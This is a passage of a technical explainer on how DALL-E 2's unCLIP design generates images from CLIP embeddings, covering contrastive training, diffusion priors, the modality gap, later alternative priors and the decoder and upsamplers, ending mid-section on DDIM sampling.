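# Generating from CLIP image embeddings in unCLIP and DALL-E 2

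## What are CLIP, unCLIP and DALL-E 2?

DALL-E 2 is an OpenAI system that generates a few images from a written caption. It was the first product to use a design that OpenAI calls unCLIP, which combines two models. The first, the prior, turns the caption into a numerical summary of an image that does not exist yet. The second, the decoder, generates an image that matches the summary. The format of the summary comes from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI had built earlier to match images with captions. The design is called unCLIP because the decoder reverses CLIP's image network, which turns images into summaries. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) is the main technical account.

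Ramesh and colleagues published the paper on April 13, 2022. OpenAI began a preview for a limited number of trusted users the same month, and by May it was ready to add up to 1,000 people a week, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). The paid beta began on July 20, with invitations for a million people on the waitlist, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI removed the waitlist in September. DALL-E 3 followed in 2023 and the GPT Image models in March 2025. DALL-E 2 is now retired. OpenAI removed it from its API on May 12, 2026, along with DALL-E 3, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

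### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents an image or a text. The numbers give the coordinates of a point, which can also be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The CLIP embeddings in the unCLIP paper have 1,024 numbers each, but this example uses three. Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has the embedding (2, 1, 0), the caption "a dog by the sea" has (3, 2, 1), and the caption "a bowl of soup" has (0, 1, 3).

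Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 8 / (√5 × √14), or about 0.96, for the photo and the dog caption, and 1 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.14, for the photo and the soup caption. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result, so (4, 2, 0) would score 1 against the photo.

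### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. The two embeddings have the same number of entries, so one can compute their cosine similarity. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

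OpenAI first trained a network to produce the words of each caption from its image. This network took three times as long to reach a given accuracy at recognising the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, as a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without regard to order. Replacing word prediction with matching made training another four times as efficient. OpenAI chose matching for this efficiency in learning to recognise things, not with a picture generator in mind.

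The task works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Write $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity between image j and caption k. There are N × N of these, and only the N on the diagonal, $s_{jj}$, belong to true pairs. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

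The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption j, out of all the images in the batch. If both were 1 for every pair, the loss would be zero. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training adjusts τ from an initial value of 0.07 down to a minimum of 0.01.

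The loss depends on the gap between an image's similarity to its own caption and its similarity to the other captions, so an image and its caption don't need to have the same embedding. For example, if an image in a batch of two has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, the correct caption gets a probability of about 81% at a temperature of 0.07 and more than 99.99% at 0.01. Both probabilities would be the same if the similarities were 0.90 and 0.80.

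This is called a contrastive loss, and it rewards only telling a caption apart from the others in its batch. In the example of the dog on the beach, if no other caption in the batch mentions a dog on a beach, an embedding that records "dog" and "beach" is enough for a near-perfect score. Recording which way the dog faces, or how many people stand behind it, helps only if another caption differs on just that point. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each caption is compared with 32,767 others, but captions collected from across the internet will seldom include two that differ in only one detail.

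The loss doesn't penalise extra detail either, so an encoder may well keep information in the embedding that training didn't reward. The formula gives a reason to suspect that certain information is missing from a CLIP image embedding, but it takes experiments to find out whether it is.

### Diffusion models, guidance and GLIDE

The decoder in unCLIP is a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, set out the standard recipe. Take a training image $x_0$ and add a little random noise to it, over and over, until after T steps almost nothing but noise remains. Then train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to look at an image $x_t$ from some point along the way and predict the noise $\epsilon$ in it, with the squared error as the loss:

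$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right]$$

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly subtracting some of the predicted noise until a clean picture is left. A different $x_T$ will generally give a different picture. If the network also receives a caption or any other condition during training, its predictions come to depend on that condition, and the picture follows it. The same method works on lists of numbers other than pixels, and one version of unCLIP's prior uses it to generate embeddings.

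Guidance is a way to make the picture follow its condition more closely than it otherwise would. In the version that matters here, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, training blanks out the condition for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the condition c and without it (written ∅). Sampling then combines the two predictions:

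$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the condition makes. With the guidance scale s at 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditional sampling. At 3, it triples the difference. Stronger guidance reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three clusters of points, one for each class, which move apart and shrink as guidance gets stronger. Pictures likewise get cleaner and more typical of their caption, but also more like each other. This trade-off also occurs in later models, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes it in much the same terms.

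Nichol and colleagues built GLIDE from these parts, and it is the natural comparison for unCLIP. It generates pictures directly from the caption, with no CLIP image embedding in between. A text network splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each one. The picture network can use all of these vectors at every layer that has attention, a mechanism for drawing selectively on parts of an input. The main model has 3.5 billion parameters and makes 64 × 64 pixel pictures, which a second diffusion model enlarges to 256 × 256. Nichol and colleagues also tried steering GLIDE with CLIP, by adjusting each half-finished picture to increase its similarity with the caption. Human raters preferred classifier-free guidance for realism and for match to the caption.

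Raters also preferred GLIDE to the first DALL-E, a quite different system from January 2021, 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% of the time for match to the caption. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page reports that raters preferred DALL-E 2 to the first DALL-E 88.8% and 71.7% of the time on the same two measures. OpenAI ran the two comparisons separately, so the small differences mean little. Most of the improvement that the public saw in April 2022 seems to have been present already in GLIDE, which did not use a CLIP image embedding as an intermediate step.

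### The two-step design

Slides by Aditya Ramesh, the paper's lead author, in NYU's *Text to Image models* lecture, give the route from caption to picture as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a CLIP text embedding, $z_t$.
2. The prior takes the caption and $z_t$ and generates a CLIP image embedding, $z_i$.
3. The decoder takes $z_i$, and optionally the caption, and generates a picture.

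Two more diffusion models then enlarge the picture from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Ramesh and colleagues trained CLIP first and froze it before training the prior and the decoder, so the later training could not change what CLIP encodes in an embedding.

The justification for splitting the job is a short piece of probability. Write x for the picture and y for the caption. Then

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x,z_i\mid y)=P(x\mid z_i,y)\,P(z_i\mid y)$$

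The left side is the probability of each picture given the caption, which any text-to-image system is meant to model. The first equality holds because CLIP's image encoder always gives the same embedding $z_i$ for the same picture x, so including $z_i$ adds no new condition. The second equality is the chain rule, by which the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. The prior models the last factor, and the decoder models the one before it. If both models were perfect, drawing an embedding from the prior and then a picture from the decoder would produce pictures with exactly the right probabilities for the caption.

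The same algebra works for any deterministic function of the picture, such as its average colour, so it gives no reason to prefer a CLIP embedding. It also describes perfect models, while real ones are approximations. The caption $y$ has to stay in the decoder's factor. If the decoder works from $z_i$ alone, the equation no longer holds in general, unless $z_i$ already carries everything that the caption requires of the picture. Ramesh and colleagues kept a caption input in the decoder partly for this sort of reason, though they found it little help in matching attributes to objects.

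unCLIP's prior is trained to take a caption and produce the embedding that CLIP's image encoder gave the captioned picture. Training compares the prior's output with that embedding rather than with the picture itself, so the prior isn't trained to supply details that the embedding leaves out. If CLIP gives two different pictures the same embedding, the prior's target is the same for both.

The decoder has to supply whatever the embedding lacks, and it has two other sources to draw on, the caption and the noise it starts from. Ramesh's slides divide up an existing picture in the same way, with $z_i$ for everything that CLIP recognised and $x_T$ for all the remaining variation. For a new picture $x_T$ is random, so the decoder fills any gap with something plausible. This is harmless, even welcome, where the caption left the detail open. For example, if the embedding doesn't fix which way a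 dog faces, the user gets some dogs facing left and some facing right. It is a fault when the caption did specify the detail and the decoder fails to pick it up from there, because the picture then looks finished but is wrong. This explanation is at least consistent with two of DALL-E 2's known faults, attributes on the wrong objects and misspelt text. The link to the third, social bias, is less obvious, because an embedding can carry a bias as easily as it can lose a detail.

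### The paper's models and the production system

Ramesh and colleagues trained one set of models for the paper's experiments and another for public use, though "unCLIP" and "DALL-E 2" are often treated as the same thing. The production models were similar in size to the research models but had modified architectures and were trained for longer. The team also made changes for the product, such as adding support for editing part of a picture and measures against reproducing training images. The production training set was larger, and OpenAI had filtered it for aesthetic quality and safety. The paper gives detailed settings only for the research models.

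OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives more detail on the training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Filters for violent and sexual images removed roughly 5% of them, though OpenAI says most of the removed images broke no rule. Because the filters had removed some kinds of people more often than others, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight. It also removed near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. In a test of that step, raters slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. These changes are unrelated to CLIP embeddings, but any of them could alter the images the system generates.

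The research models are therefore better for studying the effects of the design. Their decoder has the architecture of the 3.5-billion-parameter GLIDE model, and Ramesh and colleagues trained it on the same dataset as GLIDE, the about 250 million images used for the first DALL-E. Comparing unCLIP with GLIDE is close to comparing the same system with and without the CLIP embedding.

unCLIP and GLIDE aren't exactly matched. unCLIP has an additional billion parameters in its prior, and its CLIP model drew on about 650 million images, which gave it indirect access to a lot of data that GLIDE never had. Any advantage for unCLIP could be partly due to that extra data. Its decoder was also trained for only 800,000 steps, against 2.5 million for GLIDE's main model at the same batch size, which could partly explain any disadvantage. DALL-E 2, the production system, also has different training data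 and unpublished architecture changes, so a fault that appears only there is weaker evidence about the embedding than one that appears in the research models and not in GLIDE.

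## How does a caption become a CLIP image embedding?

CLIP's text encoder turns a caption into an embedding, $z_t$, in the same format as an image embedding. Giving $z_t$ directly to the decoder, without a prior, is a problem because a single caption fits many pictures and because CLIP puts text and image embeddings in different parts of the space.

### One caption, many pictures

The caption "a dog on a beach" fits both a close-up of a wet terrier and a distant shot of a labrador at sunset. CLIP gives the two photos different image embeddings, but the caption has only one text embedding, $z_t$. In the formula for the two-step design, $P(z_i\mid y)$ spreads over the many image embeddings $z_i$ that could match the caption $y$.

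A caption's text embedding $z_t$ need not match the embedding of any real picture. Suppose only two kinds of picture fit a caption, equally often, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text embedding of length 1 with the highest average similarity to both is about (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It could match a third kind of picture or none. CLIP's loss also pushes $z_t$ away from the other images in the batch, so a real text embedding won't be exactly this average, but it is still a compromise between the pictures that fit. A prior can instead return (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half.

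### The modality gap

CLIP places text embeddings in a different region from image embeddings. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photos and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with a publicly released CLIP model (not the larger one that OpenAI built for unCLIP). They scaled every embedding to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 from the centre of the text embeddings, and the two groups were completely separate. The paper calls this separation the modality gap.

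Image embeddings also point in a surprisingly narrow range of directions, as do caption embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between the embeddings of two randomly chosen images and 0.51 between those of two randomly chosen captions. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.

CLIP can still match images with captions, because its loss depends only on differences between similarities. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, split each embedding into its coordinate β along one chosen direction and a remainder, marked ⊥, at right angles to it. For an image embedding $z_i$ and a text embedding $z_t$ of length 1, the similarity is then

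$$z_i\cdot z_t=z_{i\perp}\cdot z_{t\perp}+\beta_i\beta_t$$

If $\beta_i$ is the same for every image and $\beta_t$ is the same for every caption, the last term adds the same amount to every similarity in the batch and cancels out of the probabilities in the loss. Images and captions can therefore be far apart along this direction without making any caption harder to pick out.

Real encoders come close to this simple case. Sharma and Saxena tested 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, using CLIP and a similar Google model called SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and caption centres, and the coordinate along it separated images from captions perfectly. Shifting the embeddings by a fixed amount along that direction cut the average gap to 0.058. This shift lines up the centres but leaves other differences between the two groups.

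Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues attribute it to both initialization and training. An untrained network already produces outputs that lie in a narrow cone, and networks with different random starting weights produce different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the image and text embeddings closer together increased the contrastive loss, but at higher temperatures it did not. They also trained CLIP from scratch on MS-COCO. A model that started with a gap of 1.19 finished with 1.30, and one whose gap they had reduced to 0.04 before training finished with 0.75.

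*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to training, because the gap still appeared in an idealised setting without the causes proposed in earlier work. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes it to the contrastive objective rather than to the starting weights, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from the literature as a whole. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and biased training data.

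A better CLIP might still leave unCLIP with a gap between caption embeddings and image embeddings. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares publicly available CLIP models and finds that some match images with captions about equally well but have very different gaps.

The gap matters because the decoder trains only on image embeddings. A text embedding is unlike anything it received in training, so the decoder may not produce a sensible picture from one.

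### The autoregressive prior

Ramesh and colleagues built two priors. The autoregressive one generates an embedding in the way a language model generates text, choosing one token at a time from a fixed list. An image embedding is a list of 1,024 continuous numbers, so they first had to turn it into tokens:

1. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and gives each point new coordinates along them. They kept 319 of the 1,024 coordinates. Rebuilding the embeddings from these gave an average squared error of less than 1%.
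2. They put the 319 coordinates in order, from the one that varies most to the one that varies least.
3. They divided the range of each coordinate into 1,024 buckets and replaced each value with the number of its bucket.

The result is a sequence of 319 tokens, about a third as many as without PCA. So few coordinates suffice partly because OpenAI trained this CLIP model with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding network weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. Training this way drastically reduced the number of directions in which the embeddings vary. Other CLIP models may not compress as well.

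A Transformer, a network built from attention layers, then learns to predict each token $c_k$ from the ones before it:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_{319}\mid y,d)=\prod_{k=1}^{319}P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},y,z_t,d)$$

Here y is the caption, $z_t$ is its text embedding, and d is a token explained below. All three come before the 319 tokens in the sequence, so the prior can use them in every prediction. To generate an embedding, the prior samples the tokens in order. Converting them back to coordinates and undoing the PCA gives 1,024 numbers for the decoder.

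Because of the ordering, the prior determines the picture's broad content first. When Ramesh and colleagues generated pictures from only the first few coordinates, they got roughly the right kinds of object. The later coordinates set the objects' exact shapes.

The tokens also limit how much information this prior can pass to the decoder. Each token identifies one of 1,024 buckets, which takes 10 bits, so the sequence of 319 tokens holds at most 3,190 bits, or about 400 bytes. An uncompressed 64 × 64 colour picture takes 12,288 bytes. The decoder has to get the remaining detail from the caption or generate it without guidance.

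The token d represents the dot product $z_i\cdot z_t$, the numerator of the cosine similarity, again sorted into buckets. In training, it records how well the real picture matches its caption according to CLIP. Captions from the internet vary a lot in how well they describe their pictures, and the token lets the prior learn what the embeddings of well-described pictures are like. When the system generates a new picture, there is no real $z_i$, so it picks d from the top half of the distribution.

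Ramesh and colleagues also tried restricting the choice to values above the 70th, 85th and 95th percentiles, but the top half worked best in every experiment. The modality gap may explain why higher similarity is not always better. An embedding with the highest possible similarity to $z_t$ would point in exactly the same direction as $z_t$, but image embeddings do not lie there.

### The diffusion prior

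The second prior is a diffusion model that works on the embedding's 1,024 numbers instead of on pixels, so it needs no buckets. Training takes a real image embedding $z_i$ and adds noise to it, at one of 1,000 levels, to get $z_i^{(t)}$. A Transformer then receives a sequence of inputs in this order:

1. the encoded caption
2. the CLIP text embedding $z_t$
3. an embedding of the step t, which tells the network how much noise to expect
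4. the noisy image embedding $z_i^{(t)}$
5. one extra embedding, at whose position the network outputs its prediction of the clean $z_i$

Each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The prediction therefore comes last, where all the other inputs are available.

The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the real embedding:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_i^{(t)}}\left[\|f_\theta(z_i^{(t)},t,y)-z_i\|^2\right]$$

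Here $f_\theta$ is the network, and the average is over noise levels and noisy embeddings. GLIDE's network predicts the noise, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the prior works better when it predicts the clean embedding directly.

The prior needs more than one step because it is trained with squared error. When several answers are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. At the start of sampling, the input is almost pure noise and doesn't indicate which picture to aim for, so in the example with two kinds of picture the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The sampler moves only part of the way there. By chance, the partly cleaned embedding will be a little nearer to (1, 0) or to (0, 1), and the next prediction shifts toward the nearer one. After enough steps the result settles on one of the two, and a different starting noise may lead to the other.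 Ramesh and colleagues used 64 steps.

They also multiplied the embeddings by 17.2 before adding noise. Their noise settings came from earlier work on images, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1. If an embedding of 1,024 numbers has length 1, the typical size of an entry is about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. Noise suited to pixels would swamp numbers that small almost at once. Multiplying by 17.2 raises the typical size to about 0.54 and matches the variance of real pixel values, so they could reuse the settings.

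This prior has no dot-product token. Instead, the system generates two image embeddings for each caption and keeps the one with the higher dot product with $z_t$. This selection is quite mild, since the better of two random draws falls, on average, at the 67th percentile of what the prior would produce for that caption. Still, CLIP affects the result twice, because it defines the prior's target and is then used to select between the prior's outputs.

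Both priors have about a billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues trained them on the same 250 million or so images as the decoder, in batches of 4,096. The autoregressive prior trained for a million steps and the diffusion prior for 600,000, or about 16 and 10 passes through the data. In early tests, adding the noisier data used for CLIP to the prior and decoder's training set made the pictures worse. The researchers left out the text information in 10% of training examples so that they could apply guidance to the prior. In their tests of aesthetic quality, guiding the prior hurt the results, so they guided only the decoder.

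The diffusion prior did better than the autoregressive prior in all the paper's comparisons and took less compute to train. Some of the differences were small. On MS-COCO captions, for example, the system's FID was 10.39 with the diffusion prior and 10.63 with the autoregressive one. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

Few later papers examined this part of the design. *Shifted Diffusion for Text-to-image Generation* (2022) criticizes starting from pure noise, because real image embeddings fill only a very small region of the space and part of the sampling process is spent just reaching it. Shifted Diffusion instead starts from an image embedding already inside that region. According to *PRedItOR* (2023), this starting embedding comes from a collection of image clusters.

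### Does the prior matter?

In his slides for the NYU lecture, Ramesh asks why a prior is needed and compares pictures from the same decoder under different conditions. The pictures were clearly the worst with only the caption, reasonable with the caption plus $z_t$ in place of the image embedding, and better still with an embedding from the prior. The first result is not a fair test of generating from captions alone, because the decoder had to do so in only 5% of its training examples. GLIDE, which was trained for that task, does it better.

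Ramesh and colleagues then measured the difference using smaller models. They trained one decoder to work from text embeddings, with no prior, and a small unCLIP stack with a diffusion prior and a decoder that works from image embeddings. The stack had an FID of 7.99, which rose to 16.55 when they skipped the prior and fed text embeddings straight into its decoder. The decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16.

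Swapping in the text embedding makes the results much worse, but most of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between training and use, since a decoder trained on text embeddings works fairly well with them. The two-step design improves the score further, from 9.16 to 7.99, though some of that gain could come from having an extra model.

Human judgements were similar. People preferred the full stack to the text-embedding decoder 57.0% of the time (±3.1 points) for photorealism, a modest but clear advantage, and 53.1% of the time (±3.1 points) for match to the caption, which is barely distinguishable from no preference. Ramesh and colleagues didn't report the same comparison at full size, so a large decoder trained on text embeddings might have closed the remaining gap or fallen further behind.

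Kandinsky, an open-source system that also has a prior and a decoder, provides a second test. Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues (2023) tried several priors in it and measured FID on MS-COCO along with CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of similarity between the finished picture and the caption.

| Prior | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None, text embedding used directly | 25.92 | 0.256 |
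| One linear layer | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| 18 residual blocks | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion | 9.86 | 0.287 |

Using the text embedding directly again gave a poor FID. More surprisingly, the best FID came from the linear prior, which computes each number of the image embedding as a weighted sum of the numbers in the text embedding. Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained a linear prior on just 500 pictures of cats, and it produced a good picture for "astronaut riding a horse".

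The modality gap helps explain this. If text and image embeddings differ mainly by a nearly constant offset, 500 pictures of almost any subject should be enough to learn it. But Kandinsky's decoder also receives text embeddings of the caption separately, and the astronaut and the horse could have come from those.

The linear prior always returns the same embedding for the same caption, so any variety has to come from the decoder. FID doesn't fully measure this limitation. The diffusion prior also had the best CLIP score and the best human ratings. There is therefore strong evidence for using some kind of prior when the decoder is trained on image embeddings, but weaker evidence that the prior has to be a billion-parameter diffusion model.

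### ECLIPSE and smaller priors

Patel, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ECLIPSE*, challenged the large prior directly. Their replacement has 33 or 34 million parameters, depending on the decoder, and doesn't use diffusion. It takes the text embedding and some random noise and outputs an image embedding $\hat z_i$ in a single pass. For one training pair, the loss is

$$L=\|\hat z_i-z_i\|^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat z_i,\,z_t)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat z_i,\,z_t^{(k)})/\tau}}$$

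The first part pulls the output towards the real image embedding. The second is a contrastive loss like CLIP's own, where k runs over all the captions in the batch. It pulls the output towards the right caption and away from the others. This is meant to let the prior train on fewer pairs by using what CLIP learned from hundreds of millions. The weight λ is 0.2 and can't be much higher, because the second part alone would pull the output out of the image region and towards the text embedding.

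Patel and colleagues attached their priors to two existing decoders, one from Kandinsky 2.2 and one from Karlo, an open system modelled on unCLIP. Training took about 200 GPU hours. For Kandinsky, they used 5 million image-caption pairs, while the original billion-parameter prior used 177 million. They tested the results on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether pictures have the colours, shapes, textures and positions described in the caption. The small prior scored 0.612 for colour and 0.543 for shape, compared with 0.577 and 0.500 for the original. It scored about the same for positions and had a slightly better FID, 19.16 compared with 20.48. With Karlo's decoder, the FIDs were worse than the original's.

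The contrastive part of the loss noticeably improved the results. With the same small network and 5 million pairs, squared error alone gave a colour score of 0.538, and a small diffusion prior gave 0.571.

Patel and colleagues measured overall preference with PickScore, a model that predicts which of two pictures people would choose. By this measure, ECLIPSE beat other small priors trained on the same data 71.6% of the time and a group of larger systems 63.36% of the time, but it lost to Kandinsky's original prior. Patel and colleagues suggest that the original's much larger training set may contain more attractive images.

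They also tested whether the diffusion process is useful. With the original Kandinsky 2.1 prior, taking more steps lowered the preference predicted by PickScore, and so did the fresh noise that the sampler adds between steps. This evidence against the diffusion prior is limited because PickScore compares pictures one pair at a time. It doesn't measure variety among several pictures of the same caption, which is the main advantage of sampling over a single prediction.

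ECLIPSE gives up some variety by design. Its squared error is lowest when the output is the average of the embeddings that fit the caption, regardless of the noise input, and the contrastive term doesn't encourage different outputs for different noise. It may well be good enough for a user who wants one picture, but less so for someone who wants many different ones.

### A prior without training

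*Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (Dell'Erba and Bagdanov, 2025) replaces the trained prior with an optimization procedure. It starts from a random input and adjusts it over 1,000 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the resulting embedding and $z_t$. The Kandinsky 2.2 decoder then generates a picture from the final embedding. This is far slower than a single pass through a network like ECLIPSE, but it needs no training.

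Without further constraints, the search in effect recovers the text embedding $z_t$, which was available from the start, roughly as expected from the geometry. In the version with six adjustable vectors, similarity to $z_t$ rose to about 0.93, compared with about 0.65 for ECLIPSE's outputs, and the pictures looked much like those generated from $z_t$ itself.

Dell'Erba and Bagdanov therefore added a penalty for leaving the image region, and tried two versions. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding z is from the average of real image embeddings, μ, while allowing for how much they vary in each direction:

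$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ records that variation. Both quantities were computed from 40,000 MS-COCO images. The results were sensitive to the weight on this penalty. At 0.05 or more, the system generated a generic room whatever the caption, and the best pictures came at 0.009. The other version of the penalty finds the MS-COCO image whose embedding is most similar to $z_t$ and pulls the search towards that embedding. This nearest-neighbour penalty gave better pictures than the first, often close to ECLIPSE's in quality.

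The benchmark scores tell a different story. These come from T2I-CompBench++, an expanded version of the benchmark that Patel and colleagues used:

| Embedding given to the decoder | Similarity to $z_t$ | Colour | Texture | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding itself | 1 | 0.603 | 0.695 | 0.457 |
| Search, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.596 | 0.681 | 0.450 |
| Search, nearest neighbour | 0.88 | 0.556 | 0.602 | 0.415 |
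| ECLIPSE | 0.65 | 0.563 | 0.558 | 0.410 |
| Search, Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.547 | 0.636 | 0.389 |

Using the text embedding without a prior gives the highest average score and beats ECLIPSE in every category except three-dimensional positions. Yet Dell'Erba and Bagdanov found the resulting pictures less realistic, and they call this a "metric problem". Much of the benchmark consists of asking a separate model simple questions about the picture, such as whether the book is red, so a crude-looking picture can pass. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov argue that the text embedding expresses such attributes most purely, and that a prior contributes by combining them into a convincing whole, which the benchmark hardly measures.

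Their evidence for the claim about realism is example pictures rather than ratings, but the earlier FID results also support it. Skipping the prior more than doubled FID both for Ramesh and colleagues' small stack and for Kandinsky with its diffusion prior.

The benchmark isn't necessarily wrong. Models other than CLIP do the scoring in five of the six categories, so the high scores don't come only from CLIP scoring images made from its own embedding. The text embedding may produce the requested colours and textures more often, even though the pictures look worse. If so, using a prior makes the images more realistic but slightly less faithful to the caption.

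The same trade-off may explain ECLIPSE's mixed results against the large Kandinsky prior. ECLIPSE's contrastive loss pulls its outputs towards the text embedding, which should help with colour and shape, and ECLIPSE did score higher on those. But the large prior scored higher on PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer.

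## How does the decoder turn an embedding into a picture?

The decoder takes the 1,024 numbers of a CLIP image embedding, $z_i$, and generates a matching 64 × 64 pixel picture. It works like GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter model, except that it receives $z_i$ as well as the caption.

### How the embedding and the caption enter the decoder

Like the diffusion prior, the decoder receives a timestep embedding, which indicates how much noise its input contains. This embedding feeds into every block of the network. Ramesh and colleagues pass the CLIP embedding $z_i$ through a learned projection, which computes weighted sums of its numbers, and add the result to the timestep embedding. The CLIP embedding can therefore affect the whole picture at every step.

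A second projection turns $z_i$ into four extra tokens. The decoder appends them to the sequence of up to 256 token vectors that GLIDE's text encoder produces for the caption. The decoder's attention layers work on internal grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, and each position can attend to any of the tokens. The four tokens contain no more information than $z_i$, and the design doesn't tie any of them to a particular object or region.

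The caption tokens work as they do in GLIDE, though they do little to keep each colour with the right object.

### Training with missing inputs

To allow classifier-free guidance, Ramesh and colleagues blanked out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time during training. If the two choices are independent, training examples divide as follows:

| | Caption present | Caption dropped |
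|---|---|---|
| Embedding present | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Embedding dropped | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |

The paper reports that the decoder trained on captions alone 5% of the time, which matches the table, but it doesn't state that the choices are independent. Another passage gives 5% as the rate for dropping the embedding, which probably refers to the same caption-only case.

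The decoder trained on about 82 million examples that had a caption but no embedding. GLIDE's main model trained on about 5.1 billion captioned examples, some 60 times as many, which helps explain why GLIDE works better from captions alone. The 45% of the decoder's examples with only an embedding prepare it to work from a photo that has no caption, and the 5% with neither train the unconditional prediction that guidance requires.

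### From 64 to 1,024 pixels

Two diffusion models, called upsamplers, enlarge the decoder's output. Each starts from noise at the larger size and is conditioned on the smaller picture.

| Stage | Output | Parameters | Sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 64 × 64 | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| First upsampler | 256 × 256 | 700 million | 27 |
| Second upsampler | 1,024 × 1,024 | 300 million | 15 |

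Ramesh and colleagues slightly damaged the smaller pictures during training so that the upsamplers would cope with imperfect input. They blurred the input to the first upsampler and applied a more varied mix of damage to the input of the second. To save compute, they trained on random crops a quarter of the target size. This works because the upsamplers use only convolutions and no attention layers. A convolution computes each position from its neighbours, so it can run on a picture of any size.

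The open system Karlo takes far fewer steps. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, sets Karlo's defaults at 25 decoder steps and 7 upsampling steps. The default settings also apply guidance to the prior, though Ramesh and colleagues found that this hurt aesthetic quality.

unCLIP's upsamplers receive neither the caption nor the CLIP embedding. Ramesh and colleagues tried giving them the caption and found no benefit. Anything that the caption specifies must therefore be visible in the 64 × 64 picture, where each pixel corresponds to a block of 256 pixels in the final one. A distant face or a small letter may cover only a few pixels at that stage, and the upsamplers have to guess the rest.

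The paper's pictures of complex scenes, such as Times Square, lack detail. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the low starting resolution is the cause and expect that a higher one would help but require more compute. If they are right, some of DALL-E 2's faults in small details are not caused by the CLIP embedding.

### The two-part code

The decoder can also work from an existing picture x, which lets users edit the picture or examine what CLIP records about it. CLIP's image encoder gives $z_i$ directly, but it is harder to find a starting noise $x_T$ from which the decoder would reproduce x.

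Ordinary diffusion sampling adds fresh noise at each step, so the same $x_T$ can lead to many pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced DDIM, a sampling method that can run without this fresh noise. It needs no retraining, and it makes the picture depend only on $x_T$ and the condition, as *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) explains. Each step first estimates the clean picture and then puts back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise:

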